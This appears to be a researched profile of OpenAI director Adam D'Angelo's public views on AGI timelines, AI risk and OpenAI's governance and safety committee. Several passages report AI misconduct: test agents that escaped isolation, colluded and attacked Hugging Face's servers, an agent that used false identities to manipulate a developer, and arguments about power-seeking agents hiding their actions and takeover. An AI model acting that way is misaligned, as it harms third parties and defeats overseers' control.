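# Adam D'Angelo's public statements on AGI, AI safety and the governance of OpenAI

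## Who is Adam D'Angelo, and why do his remarks on AI matter?

Adam D'Angelo (born 1984) is an American internet entrepreneur and a director of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He studied computer science at the California Institute of Technology and was Facebook's first chief technology officer from 2006 to 2008. In 2009 he and Charlie Cheever, another former Facebook engineer, founded Quora, a website where people answer one another's questions. D'Angelo ran Quora until November 2026, when John Peacock became chief executive and D'Angelo moved to executive chair.

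D'Angelo has sat on OpenAI's board since 2018. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity; AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In November 2023, D'Angelo and three other directors fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Of the four, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes him as the board's longest-serving director. He also sits on the board committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, so his views on how fast AI is moving and how dangerous it is may affect decisions that very few people get to make. His public remarks are a loose guide to those decisions, because the committee discloses little about its work and he has mostly spoken in public as the head of Quora.

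Quora has its own stake in AI through Poe, a service it launched in December 2022 that gives users one interface to many companies' AI models, including OpenAI's. *Highlights from #GenSF featuring Adam D'Angelo* (2024), published by the venture capital firm Lightspeed, gives D'Angelo's account of Poe's origins. Around 2022 Quora tried using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to answer questions on its site. The model's answers could be worse than an expert's, but they came instantly, which helped people who could not wait for an expert or afford one. D'Angelo thought this called for something closer to a private messaging app than to a public site like Quora. He put ten Quora engineers on the project, and by mid-2024 users could build their own chatbots on nearly two dozen underlying models. D'Angelo was therefore helping to govern OpenAI while running a business that offered its models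 alongside those of its competitors, and this overlap later contributed to a dispute about conflicts of interest.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger-scale research, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the new company. The subsidiary capped investors' returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that, under the old terms, any profit beyond 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit. The idea was that if AGI ever produced enormous wealth, most of it would belong to a charity.

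OpenAI had also promised to reserve AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, but its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property did not cover those technologies. At least on paper, the directors could therefore build AGI and decide not to sell it. This point comes from the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that has criticised OpenAI's move away from this structure.

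All of this authority lay with a board that had only six members in November 2023. Altman, the board's chair Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The members from outside the company were D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A majority of four could dismiss the chief executive without asking the company's investors.

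### The ouster

*OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) is a news report on the events of the first day.

- 17 November 2023: D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever removed Altman, who learned of it from Sutskever on a video call at noon. OpenAI's announcement gave as the reason that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, and that this hindered the board's work. The company declined to say what the lack of candour concerned. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also took the chair from Brockman, who resigned from the company later that day.
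- 19–20 November: The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
- 21 November: OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became its chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. D'Angelo was the third member.
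- March 2024: Altman regained a board seat. New directors arrived at the same time, among them Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

Summers has since left the board.

### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give its business arm full control of operations and to leave the nonprofit with charitable work in fields such as health and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated for most of a year and obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

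Under this version, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, has a stated public purpose besides profit. The cap on returns is gone, and every shareholder now owns ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at the closing, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years.

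The Foundation controls the Group through its power to appoint directors and replace them at any time. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission. On other matters, they may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal but a significant downgrade from the control the nonprofit used to have. OpenAI, by contrast, claimed "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" in *Built to benefit everyone*, its announcement of the change.

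The Foundation and the Group have nearly the same directors, so the people who are supposed to hold the company to its mission are largely supervising themselves. D'Angelo sits on both boards. As a Foundation director he owes loyalty to its charitable mission, but as a Group director he must also consider shareholders, except on matters of safety and security. The attorneys general require directors who sit on both boards to attend yearly training on their separate duties. Transformer adds that the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". That may or may not be true of the newer directors, but D'Angelo once voted to fire him.

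OpenAI classes D'Angelo as an independent director, meaning a board member who is not an employee. The restructuring terms also require an independent director of the Group to have no relationship or interest that could compromise his or her judgement. The Group's board itself decides who meets this requirement.

### The Safety and Security Committee

D'Angelo's views on risk can influence OpenAI's decisions most directly through this committee. The board created it on 28 May 2024, as the company was starting to train its next major model. Taylor initially chaired the committee, and D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman were its other directors (OpenAI, 2024). Five of the company's own technical and policy experts were also members. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first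 task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards.

The committee gained real authority that September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Altman left the committee. Under later agreements with the attorneys general, it is a committee of the Foundation, its chair may not be a director of the Group, and it oversees how all of OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The full extent of these powers is unclear because the document that apparently defines them, also from September 2024, is not public.

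Kolter, D'Angelo and Nakasone were all members in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy, whose article is labelled as written with AI help. Its profile of Seligman does not mention the committee, and it is unclear whether she still has a seat. In September the OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano as a new member. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he has since evaluated advanced models for the US government. The committee in late 2026 therefore includes at least Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Christiano. Of the four, only D'Angelo was a member when it was founded.

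Christiano, like Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the Group's. He is the second such director, and OpenAI had committed to having two within a year of its restructuring. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members of the committee take these issues. That presumably includes D'Angelo, but the remark is a courtesy from a new colleague and names nobody.

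Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's direction, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had held up other releases, and he recalled no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this testimony but noted that outsiders don't know which models were involved or what worried the committee.

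The same group doubts that the committee is equipped for its job. All its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that it has staff of its own. The group points to an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, in which models under evaluation escaped their test environment. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI employees had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and decided they did not need to stop it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told D'Angelo and the rest of the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

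In 2025, Not For Private Gain raised a subtler worry about the Foundation's finances, arguing that the warrant rewards fast growth and could bias the committee when caution would serve the public better. The incentive is real but remote, because the payout depends on the share price after 15 years and goes to a charity, not to the directors who decide on a release.

### His public statements

In his longer appearances, D'Angelo has talked about Quora, Poe and the general course of AI. D'Angelo's *Knowledge Sharing and AI* (2019) contains the slides from a talk he gave in Japan that year. A few months after the ouster he gave TechCrunch an interview, published as Mehta's *An interview with Quora CEO Adam D'Angelo on adding more AI tools*, and in 2025 he spoke with the record producer Rick Rubin for two hours on the podcast episode *Adam D'Angelo* (2025). Later that year he discussed the distance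 to AGI with Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, on the podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He also signed the CAIS statement, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

The record contains far less on OpenAI's governance, only a short post from when he joined the board and some remarks to Forbes ten months before the ouster. None of his later appearances is primarily about the ouster. The sources also vary in how closely they preserve his words. Lightspeed, for instance, edited its conversation for clarity and brevity, so the phrasing there may not be exactly his.

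| Date | Place | Subject | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Twitter | Joining OpenAI's board | His own text |
| 17 December 2019 | Government symposium, Japan | AI and the sharing of knowledge; Quora | His own slides |
| January 2023 | Interview with Forbes | OpenAI's nonprofit control and capped profits | Press quotation |
| May 2023 | CAIS statement, online | Risk of extinction from AI | His signature under a shared text |
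| 2024 | Interview with TechCrunch | Poe; AI tools for Quora; Quora's relationship with OpenAI | Press interview |
| 18 June 2024 (published) | Lightspeed event series, San Francisco | Poe; AI start-ups; one answer on OpenAI's early research | Edited interview |
| 30 April 2025 | Rick Rubin's podcast | His career; Facebook; Quora; AI's effect on society | Recording, about two hours |
| November 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz podcast | How far away AGI is | Recording |

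## How fast does he think AI is moving, and how much does he think AGI matters?

D'Angelo has described AI as a turning point in human history since at least 2019, and since 2024 he has argued that its rapid progress will continue. He has rarely given dates for his predictions. His clearest dated forecast, from November 2025, was that AI would automate remote work within about five years.

### A new era: 2019 to 2023

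In December 2019, D'Angelo gave a talk to a Japanese government symposium that was largely an introduction to Quora. Its opening slides listed four steps in how people share knowledge: language in 200,000 BC, the printing press in 1439, the internet in 1983 and AI "today". A slide titled "The Future: Accelerated Coevolution" then showed a loop in which better AI improves knowledge sharing, which in turn improves AI, along a time axis towards "Singularity...". The word usually means a point at which machines improve so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows.

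The slide gives no date for this, and the three dots leave it unclear how literally he meant it. The slide was also good advertising for Quora, which D'Angelo put in the place that books and internet forums had held in earlier eras. The loop presented sites like Quora as one cause of better AI. He still held that view in 2025, when he told Rick Rubin that Quora turns people's knowledge into a form that AI can use.

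On 20 August 2023, three months before the ouster, he predicted on X that the creation of AGI "will probably be the most important event in the history of the world" and would happen "in our lifetimes". Five days later he posted that "we (or our artificial descendants)" would one day divide history into the eras before and after AGI, much as people now separate prehistory from modern times.

These are his strongest statements about how much AGI matters. They are much weaker as forecasts, because D'Angelo was in his late thirties and "our lifetimes" could easily mean fifty years. His mention of artificial descendants also leaves open whether humans will write the history, but he raised this possibility only in passing and did not explain it. He was excited, calling it "incredible" to live through such a time, but calling an event the most important in history does not imply that it will be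 good.

### Why he expected progress to continue

D'Angelo gave his reasons the following March in *Bringing AI to the Masses* (D'Angelo and George, 2024), an interview with David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. George asked whether the scaling laws still held, meaning whether language models still improved predictably as developers trained them with more data and computing power. D'Angelo said they had held so far, and he expected exponential progress to "go on for many years".

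He expected obstacles, some of which would probably take very creative breakthroughs to overcome, but he thought the industry would get past them, mainly because it had attracted so much talent and capital. That is a fair reason to doubt that any one problem will stop AI, but it is a poor guide to timing because nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come.

He was more cautious about whether AI would make people unnecessary. He told George that humans would always play some role, because they know things that are not on the internet or in any book, and a language model cannot learn those things. He also expected models to make fewer factual errors over time without ever becoming perfectly reliable, so people would still want to know which person or publication a claim came from. These views suit the owner of a site that collects human knowledge, but he made the point about unwritten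 knowledge again later, when he explained what was holding AI back.

In July 2024, D'Angelo spoke at an event in San Francisco run by Turing, a company that sells training services for language models. Turing's *The Future of AGI* (2025) quotes him defining AGI as "software that can do everything a human can do". According to the same report, he imagined AI improving itself and eventually taking over complex work from human researchers. But he predicted that AGI would change people's roles without eliminating them and would speed up economic growth. He was also optimistic about jobs for software developers, and compared learning the basics of programming with learning arithmetic in the age of calculators.

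These statements are hard to reconcile, because if software can do everything a developer can do, it is unclear why anyone would still need the developer. D'Angelo was most likely talking about two periods, one with the language models of 2024, which made developers more productive, and a later one with AGI. Turing's report is too condensed to settle the matter.

The discussion covered how soon AGI would arrive, but the report gives no date from him. Turing's *AGI Icons 2*, a page promoting the recording, attributes to him a more dramatic sentence about self-improving AI. That sentence is missing from Turing's fuller report and reads like advertising copy, so it is safer not to count it as his.

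### Growth, bottlenecks and the supposed bubble

D'Angelo gave his longest account of what AI might do to the economy in *Adam D'Angelo*, his interview with Rubin published on 30 April 2025. He described AI as the next in a series of transitions that changed how fast economies grew, after the evolution of humans, the start of farming about 10,000 years ago and the industrial revolution. He argued that AI would do so too, because a shortage of human labour would no longer limit what people can produce. He said that this had not happened yet, but that the world was heading towards AI that is "basically better than humans at every single thing".

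This was also his reason for denying that AI was a bubble. He accepted that markets would rise and fall and that some investments might turn out badly, but thought total spending was modest compared with the value AI could create. He argued that the investment is not excessive if anything close to his prediction is about to happen, so someone who doubts the prediction has little reason to accept the conclusion. Even someone who shares his prediction might worry about who will make the money. D'Angelo had told George a year earlier that companies a year behind the best models would face too many rivals to build a good business on technology alone.

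He expected some parts of the economy to speed up much more than others. He asked Rubin to imagine that everyone could call on thousands of workers over the internet. Some sectors would then move at ten times their present speed, and he mentioned a comparison common among people who write about AI, a century of progress in a decade. But government and regulated activities would change slowly, as would physical work until robots improved. He thought such bottlenecks would affect a significant part of the economy.

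If half of an economy grows at 20% a year instead of 2%, while the other half stays at 2%, total growth starts at 11%. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is well short of a tenfold increase. The slow half may then hold back the fast half too, since even a software company needs electricity, buildings and permits.

D'Angelo did not try to predict what this progress would consist of. He thought the future was so uncertain that the sensible thing was to keep one's options open and "ride the wave". He added that people in the labs should use what control they have to steer the technology towards a good outcome.

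### How reasoning models can train themselves

D'Angelo also explained to Rubin why he thought AI could go beyond the human knowledge it learns from. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers so that it responds helpfully. He said OpenAI's breakthrough in 2024 was training models to reason, which means working through a problem in writing before answering. Users could already get a model to do some of this by telling it to take a breath, but not reliably.

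Reasoning lets a model use more computing power on a harder question, much as a person can solve harder problems when given more time. Developers could therefore improve performance without making the model larger. D'Angelo said most earlier gains had come from more chips, more data and more money.

He pointed to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an example of the next step. It first learned from games between human players, then played against itself until it was better than any person. D'Angelo expected language models to improve in a similar way wherever a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A model can attempt a problem many times, and training then strengthens whatever led to the correct attempts, so people don't have to find better solutions first.

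Results in most jobs are harder to check automatically than code. A program can run a test on code, but it cannot easily check whether a company has hired the right manager or whether a report will persuade its readers. D'Angelo's optimism about office work therefore depends heavily on gains in mathematics and programming making models better in general. He told Rubin that he expected this but did not explain how it would happen. His next long public discussion of AI was with someone who disagreed about where progress comes from.

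### The debate with Amjad Masad

By the autumn of 2025 many people in AI had become less optimistic. Wiblin (2026), host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, recalls that OpenAI's first reasoning models had led many people to expect AGI soon. In the second half of the year, forecasts of its arrival became even later than they had been before those models appeared.

D'Angelo rejected this pessimism in a debate with Masad that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published on 7 November. a16z chose the line "I don't know what people are talking about" for the opening chapter, on why people had become so bearish. Its episode summary, *Amjad Masad & Adam D'Angelo* (2025), gives his forecast as five years until remote work is automated.

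He also defined AGI more practically than he had at Turing's event, as AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. In his view, the two remaining limits were context (the information a model needs about a particular task, company or customer) and computer use (the ability to operate ordinary software as an employee does).

The first limit resembles what he had told George about knowledge that exists only in people's heads. A new employee spends months learning which customer is difficult and why the last project failed, and much of that is never written down. By 2025, however, D'Angelo was treating missing information as a problem the industry could largely solve within a few years. If he is right, AI can automate remote work without a new theory of intelligence.

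According to a16z's summary, Masad thought the industry was "brute-forcing intelligence without understanding it". He argued that AI improves because developers put in more data and effort, and that this still depends on human experts to supply what the models learn. Two weeks earlier, he had expressed a similar view on another episode of the same podcast. *The economy doesn't need true AGI, says Replit CEO* (2025) reports that he was "bearish on true AGI breakthrough" but expected what he called functional AGI, meaning systems that learn from real-world data and could automate much of today's work.

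The two men were therefore closer on jobs than their argument about AGI suggests. Both expected AI to automate a lot of work, and both ran companies that stood to profit from it. They differed more on how AI would learn to do that work. If models can teach themselves most kinds of work, as AlphaGo taught itself Go, D'Angelo's five-year forecast looks reasonable. If each occupation needs its own experts to produce examples and judge results, progress will be slower and some jobs will probably not be automated.

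They also discussed a future in which AI can replace beginners but not experts. This would be a particular problem for the approach Masad described, because if companies stop hiring beginners, there may eventually be too few experts to train the models.

### Two different thresholds

AI that can do any remote job would fall well short of AI that is better than people "at every single thing", the standard D'Angelo had used with Rubin. The remote-work test doesn't require AI to do the job better than people. It also leaves out nursing, construction and other physical work, so AI could pass it in 2030 and still be years from replacing people in those jobs.

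His five-year forecast applies only to remote work, and he has given no comparable date for AI that surpasses people at everything. In his August 2023 posts, he did not specify which kind of AGI would divide history in two. AI that could do all remote work would be a historic change, but he told Rubin that government and physical work would delay some of its effects.

### The forecast after a year

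The five years end in late 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast right or wrong. D'Angelo's rejection of a slowdown already looks sound. Wiblin illustrates how quickly opinion changed with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 but two months later called them "alien tools" that were transforming programming. Evidence of acceleration kept accumulating in 2026.

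Wiblin found some of that evidence less decisive than it first appeared, and noted that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks, which is a serious gap for a forecast about remote work. Karpathy changed his mind about programming, where a computer can check much of the result, but many remote employees deal with vague instructions and colleagues who disagree. D'Angelo and Masad would both have predicted success in programming, so it does little to show which of them is right about other jobs.

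Progress on computer use has been clearer. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an Anthropic agent had invented false identities during a test and used them to try to manipulate a real software developer (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). The incident was alarming, but it also shows an agent pursuing a task that involved dealing with a stranger online. One incident cannot show that agents handle such tasks reliably, as an employer would need them to.

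Five years could prove too cautious an estimate if AI begins to improve itself. Axios reports that OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its work on self-improving AI, and that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence raised hundreds of millions of dollars for the same purpose. Hiring and investment show that people with money at stake take the idea seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that the loop D'Angelo drew in 2019 will soon run without human help.

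D'Angelo's forecast about automating remote work is much more plausible as a claim about what AI will be able to do by 2030 than as a claim that remote jobs will have disappeared by then. AI might be able to do every remote job while companies still employ people in most of them. In Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*, Masad describes his attempt to hand more of Replit's work to agents. The article also mentions an estimate by Chris Pedregal of the software company Granola that AI's transformation of work is only 5% complete. That number is a guess, but adoption clearly has a long way to go.

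## What has he said about the dangers of AI?

D'Angelo thinks people could lose control of AI if they build it badly, but he expects them to avoid this. He explained this view most fully in an April 2025 interview with Rick Rubin. His earlier record on the subject consists of a signature and a few posts, all from 2023. In May he signed a warning about human extinction, and in September he recommended an essay against pausing AI research.

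### A signature and a recommendation

D'Angelo signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* as "CEO, Quora, and board member, OpenAI". Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". His name appears in an archived copy of the center's page from 31 May 2023. The center verified signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

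Signing committed him to very little, because the sentence contains no probability, deadline or policy. The Center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their concern and to show how many of them shared it. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, and their companies went on building more powerful models. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that many leading signatories had not signed an earlier open letter calling for a six-month halt to developing more advanced systems. Altman had complained that the earlier letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

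D'Angelo took a similar position on X on 17 September, when he shared an essay by the AI researcher Nora Belrose. He called it "a pretty good articulation of the unintended consequences" that could follow from a pause meant to make AI safer.

### Belrose's case against a pause

Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) starts from the premise that engineers rarely get complicated things right at the first attempt, so they make them safe by watching for faults and correcting them. Under a pause, alignment researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well. She pointed as a warning to the years before 2020, when researchers had no capable general model to study and, in her view, produced theories that did little good and may have misled the field.

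Chips would also keep improving during a pause on research. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI could improve suddenly, leaving people little time to notice dangerous behaviour and fix it. Belrose believed that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps like this.

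She also doubted that a pause would cover the whole world. Any country that refused to join could gain a huge economic and military advantage, and the least cautious researchers would go to work for laboratories there. A worldwide pause would need an authority powerful enough to enforce it, which she feared could become a permanent tyranny. In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic suggested that a temporary pause could buy time for international regulation. Belrose replied that nobody could assume the regulation would follow.

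Her argument depends heavily on AI progressing gradually if governments leave it alone. If AI soon begins to improve itself, the sudden jump could come even without a pause, and the case for slowing down beforehand becomes much stronger.

Belrose was also optimistic about alignment, partly because developers can inspect and change every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Training adjusts those connections to improve a score. She concluded that training would almost surely make a secret plan to kill people less likely, because such a plan would not improve the score. One commenter objected that many tests reward planning and gaining knowledge, and that a very good planner might come to value power as a means to its goals. D'Angelo praised the essay for its account of unintended consequences, so his post does not show whether he agreed with Belrose about alignment.

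The signature is consistent with the post, because the CAIS statement concerns how much the danger matters, while Belrose asked whether one proposed remedy would make it worse. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had also signed the statement, republished her essay on his blog as *AI pause will likely backfire (guest post)*. He did not necessarily agree with all of it but thought it was worth engaging with.

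Both positions were convenient for D'Angelo, though. Signing required no sacrifice from him, while a pause could have left Poe without better models to offer. He may well have been sincere, but neither position shows what he would give up for safety.

### How readers judged him in 2023

On 25 October 2023 D'Angelo announced a scheme to pay people who built chatbots on Poe, PYMNTS reported. He wrote that it should help access to AI "diffuse throughout the world more quickly" and help small research groups earn the money they needed to train bigger models. He did not mention that someone worried mainly about dangerous AI might prefer fewer groups to train bigger models.

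But he was advertising a product, and the sums were small by the standards of the leading laboratories. In his March 2024 interview with George, D'Angelo put the cost of the most advanced models at billions of dollars. Quora was then spending millions on running models, most of which went to the large companies. He is unlikely to have expected Poe's small developers to catch up with OpenAI on their share of that money.

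After the ouster, people on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about AI risk, tried to work out the directors' views. One commenter thought D'Angelo's posts made him seem "significantly not concerned with AI risk" and was surprised to find him on OpenAI's board, but conceded that this might be a misreading "based on vibes". Others pointed to his signature on the CAIS statement, though Altman, Sutskever and Murati had also signed it, so it did little to distinguish him from them.

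Another commenter mentioned that D'Angelo sat on the board of Asana, a software company run by Dustin Moskovitz, who funds work on AI safety. This is weak evidence about D'Angelo's views, because the two men had known each other since Facebook's first summer in Palo Alto, which is reason enough for Moskovitz to want him as a director.

### The dangers he described to Rubin

In *Adam D’Angelo*, Rubin asked what dangers AI posed beyond financial ones. D'Angelo first said that a stable society depends on a certain rate of change, and that suddenly changing everything would upset it in ways he could not predict.

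He also said that AI could help people who want to do harm. At present, he argued, anyone with large ambitions needs many other people to cooperate. He gave the example of North Korea, whose leaders have had to cripple their own economy to keep total control, and said that even the Chinese Communist Party faces constraints of this kind. Powerful AI would weaken these constraints because it could do the work of the people whose cooperation is now needed. D'Angelo therefore thought it very important that the US government and other institutions people depend on be able to use AI to counter bad actors.

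This is a good argument, and it applies to more people than he named. Democratic governments also depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse an order, and companies depend on their staff. OpenAI's employees used this power against D'Angelo's own board in November 2023 by threatening to leave. Their threat would have been much weaker if AI had been doing most of their work. Giving trusted institutions better AI would not protect people from those institutions, even if it protected them from hostile states.

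Rubin also brought up HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001*, and asked whether AI might decide it no longer needed humans. D'Angelo replied that this "could happen if we don't build things in the right way". He did not know whether it was the most likely outcome, but he said people should take the concern seriously. He said that people's ability to control AI much smarter than themselves would depend on research, and he thought researchers were making a lot of progress.

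He described himself as "relatively optimistic" and said he would bet that people would find some way to stay in control. He added that it would not be clear whether they could until AI was a little further along. That is probably true, but it is also a reason for caution, since people may have less chance to correct a mistake by the time they can see it.

The interview shows that D'Angelo takes the risk of a takeover seriously, so the signature that some LessWrong readers pointed to was better evidence on this than his posts. The commenter who relied on the posts was wrong about the risk but correctly sensed that D'Angelo was not alarmed.

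Earlier in the interview, D'Angelo explained how laboratories decide whether to publish their models. He mentioned serving every possible use and earning enough to train the next model, then added that there were "maybe" other considerations about safety, legality and control, which were only just becoming bigger questions. He was describing the companies' strategies and may not have been ranking his own priorities, but this was still a rather casual way for a member of OpenAI's safety committee to introduce the subject.

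### Could AI represent people as lawyers do?

D'Angelo's main argument for optimism was an analogy with the law. People in a lawsuit usually know far less law than their lawyers, but each side has a lawyer and the system can still work. He admitted that it becomes unbalanced when one lawyer is better. He suggested that some very powerful AI systems might represent ordinary people in a similar way. But he added that someone might hack such a system, or it might betray the person it was supposed to represent. He said much of the current research was about whether people could fully trust it.

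Clients don't have to rely on their lawyer's good character, because a court can punish a lawyer who lies, a licensing body can end a lawyer's career, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to expose false claims. These checks work because judges and other lawyers understand the law about as well as the lawyer they are checking. If AI becomes much smarter than any human, other AI systems will have to do most of the checking. It is an open question whether those systems would stay loyal to people, or whether any punishment would deter them.

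The attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 makes this worry more concrete, because it shows that separate AI agents may cooperate even when their developers intend to keep them apart. It did not directly test D'Angelo's idea, since the agents were not representing rival clients.

The analogy also works best if AI improves gradually. If one system suddenly becomes far more capable than the rest, it will outmatch everyone else's representatives. Belrose set a similar condition in 2023, when she argued that developers could use well-tested AI to help align its successor as long as the successor was only modestly more powerful. D'Angelo expects very rapid progress, which makes that condition harder to meet.

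He also offered two looser comparisons. The United States is much more powerful than many other countries but usually finds it better to trade with them than to invade. AI might also go off and explore space, just as he has better things to do than kill all the ants in his house. Neither comparison is very reassuring. Weaker countries have something to sell, whereas D'Angelo expects AI to be better than humans at everything. And people who mean ants no harm still destroy their nests when they build houses.

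D'Angelo knew that such comparisons prove little. He told Rubin that some analogies are optimistic and others pessimistic, and that people's temperament affects which ones they use. He said some people found it obvious that humans would lose control, while others dismissed them as paranoid, and he wished the two sides could talk more productively. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to his own optimism. A better conversation would rely less on analogies and more on how AI systems behave in tests.

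### A more worried colleague

Paul Christiano, who joined D'Angelo on the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, was much more pessimistic than D'Angelo. He wrote in his statement on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

He worried first about AI taking over AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to automate this work fully within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then build better automated researchers. He wrote that within six months they might make more progress in algorithms than people had made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Belrose had considered such a jump unlikely without a pause, and had referred her readers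 to an essay by Christiano on the subject.

Christiano also worried that developers train AI agents by rewarding them for getting results, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Belrose had expected training to discourage hidden plots because they would not improve a model's score. Christiano thought recent incidents suggested the danger was more than theoretical. If developers build superintelligence without much better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and he wrote that most people could then die.

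The two directors may be closer on the odds than they sound. Christiano estimated a 15% risk of disaster over three years, so he could also bet on people staying in control. D'Angelo gave no number or time limit. They differ more clearly on how to respond. Christiano called for domestic and international coordination, and for developers to slow down where necessary. D'Angelo, at least in 2025, mostly put his hopes in research.

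D'Angelo approved of Belrose's essay but might still support a delay at OpenAI. She was arguing against a government ban on a whole field of research, whereas the committee can hold back a single model. Part of her reasoning would still apply, because competitors could carry on while OpenAI waited. It is not publicly known how D'Angelo weighs that disadvantage.

D'Angelo also made his bet more than a year before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 incidents, or to have spoken at length about safety since the Rubin interview. The a16z Show's summary of his November 2025 debate with Masad covers timelines, jobs and coding agents, but not the control of AI. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September 2026 either, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї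 ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

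## What has he said about OpenAI's nonprofit board and the ouster, and how has his silence been read?

D'Angelo has said almost nothing publicly about why he voted to fire Altman. His name is on a joint memo defending the decision, but most of the evidence about his part comes from other directors, who later testified under oath. They describe him as one of the board's more active members, so lack of interest is unlikely to explain his silence.

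### What he said about nonprofit control

When D'Angelo joined the board in 2018, he wrote on Twitter that work towards general AI, with safety in mind, was important and underappreciated. In January 2023, he told Forbes there was "no outcome" in which OpenAI became one of the big five technology companies. He called OpenAI fundamentally different and hoped it could do more good for the world than another corporation of that size.

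The remark has proved a poor forecast. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by May 2026, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), and Big Technology, in *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, expected it to go public at a valuation above $1 trillion.

D'Angelo was probably thinking more about OpenAI's purpose than its size. But the cap on investors' returns, meant to protect that purpose, was loose even then. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes court papers from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, including an email in which Microsoft's chief financial officer called the limit on its first investment neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Musk's lawyers calculated that under the 2023 terms, outside investors could collect $261 billion before the nonprofit's share of profits rose above 2%. So OpenAI could have become very large without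 breaking any of its own rules.

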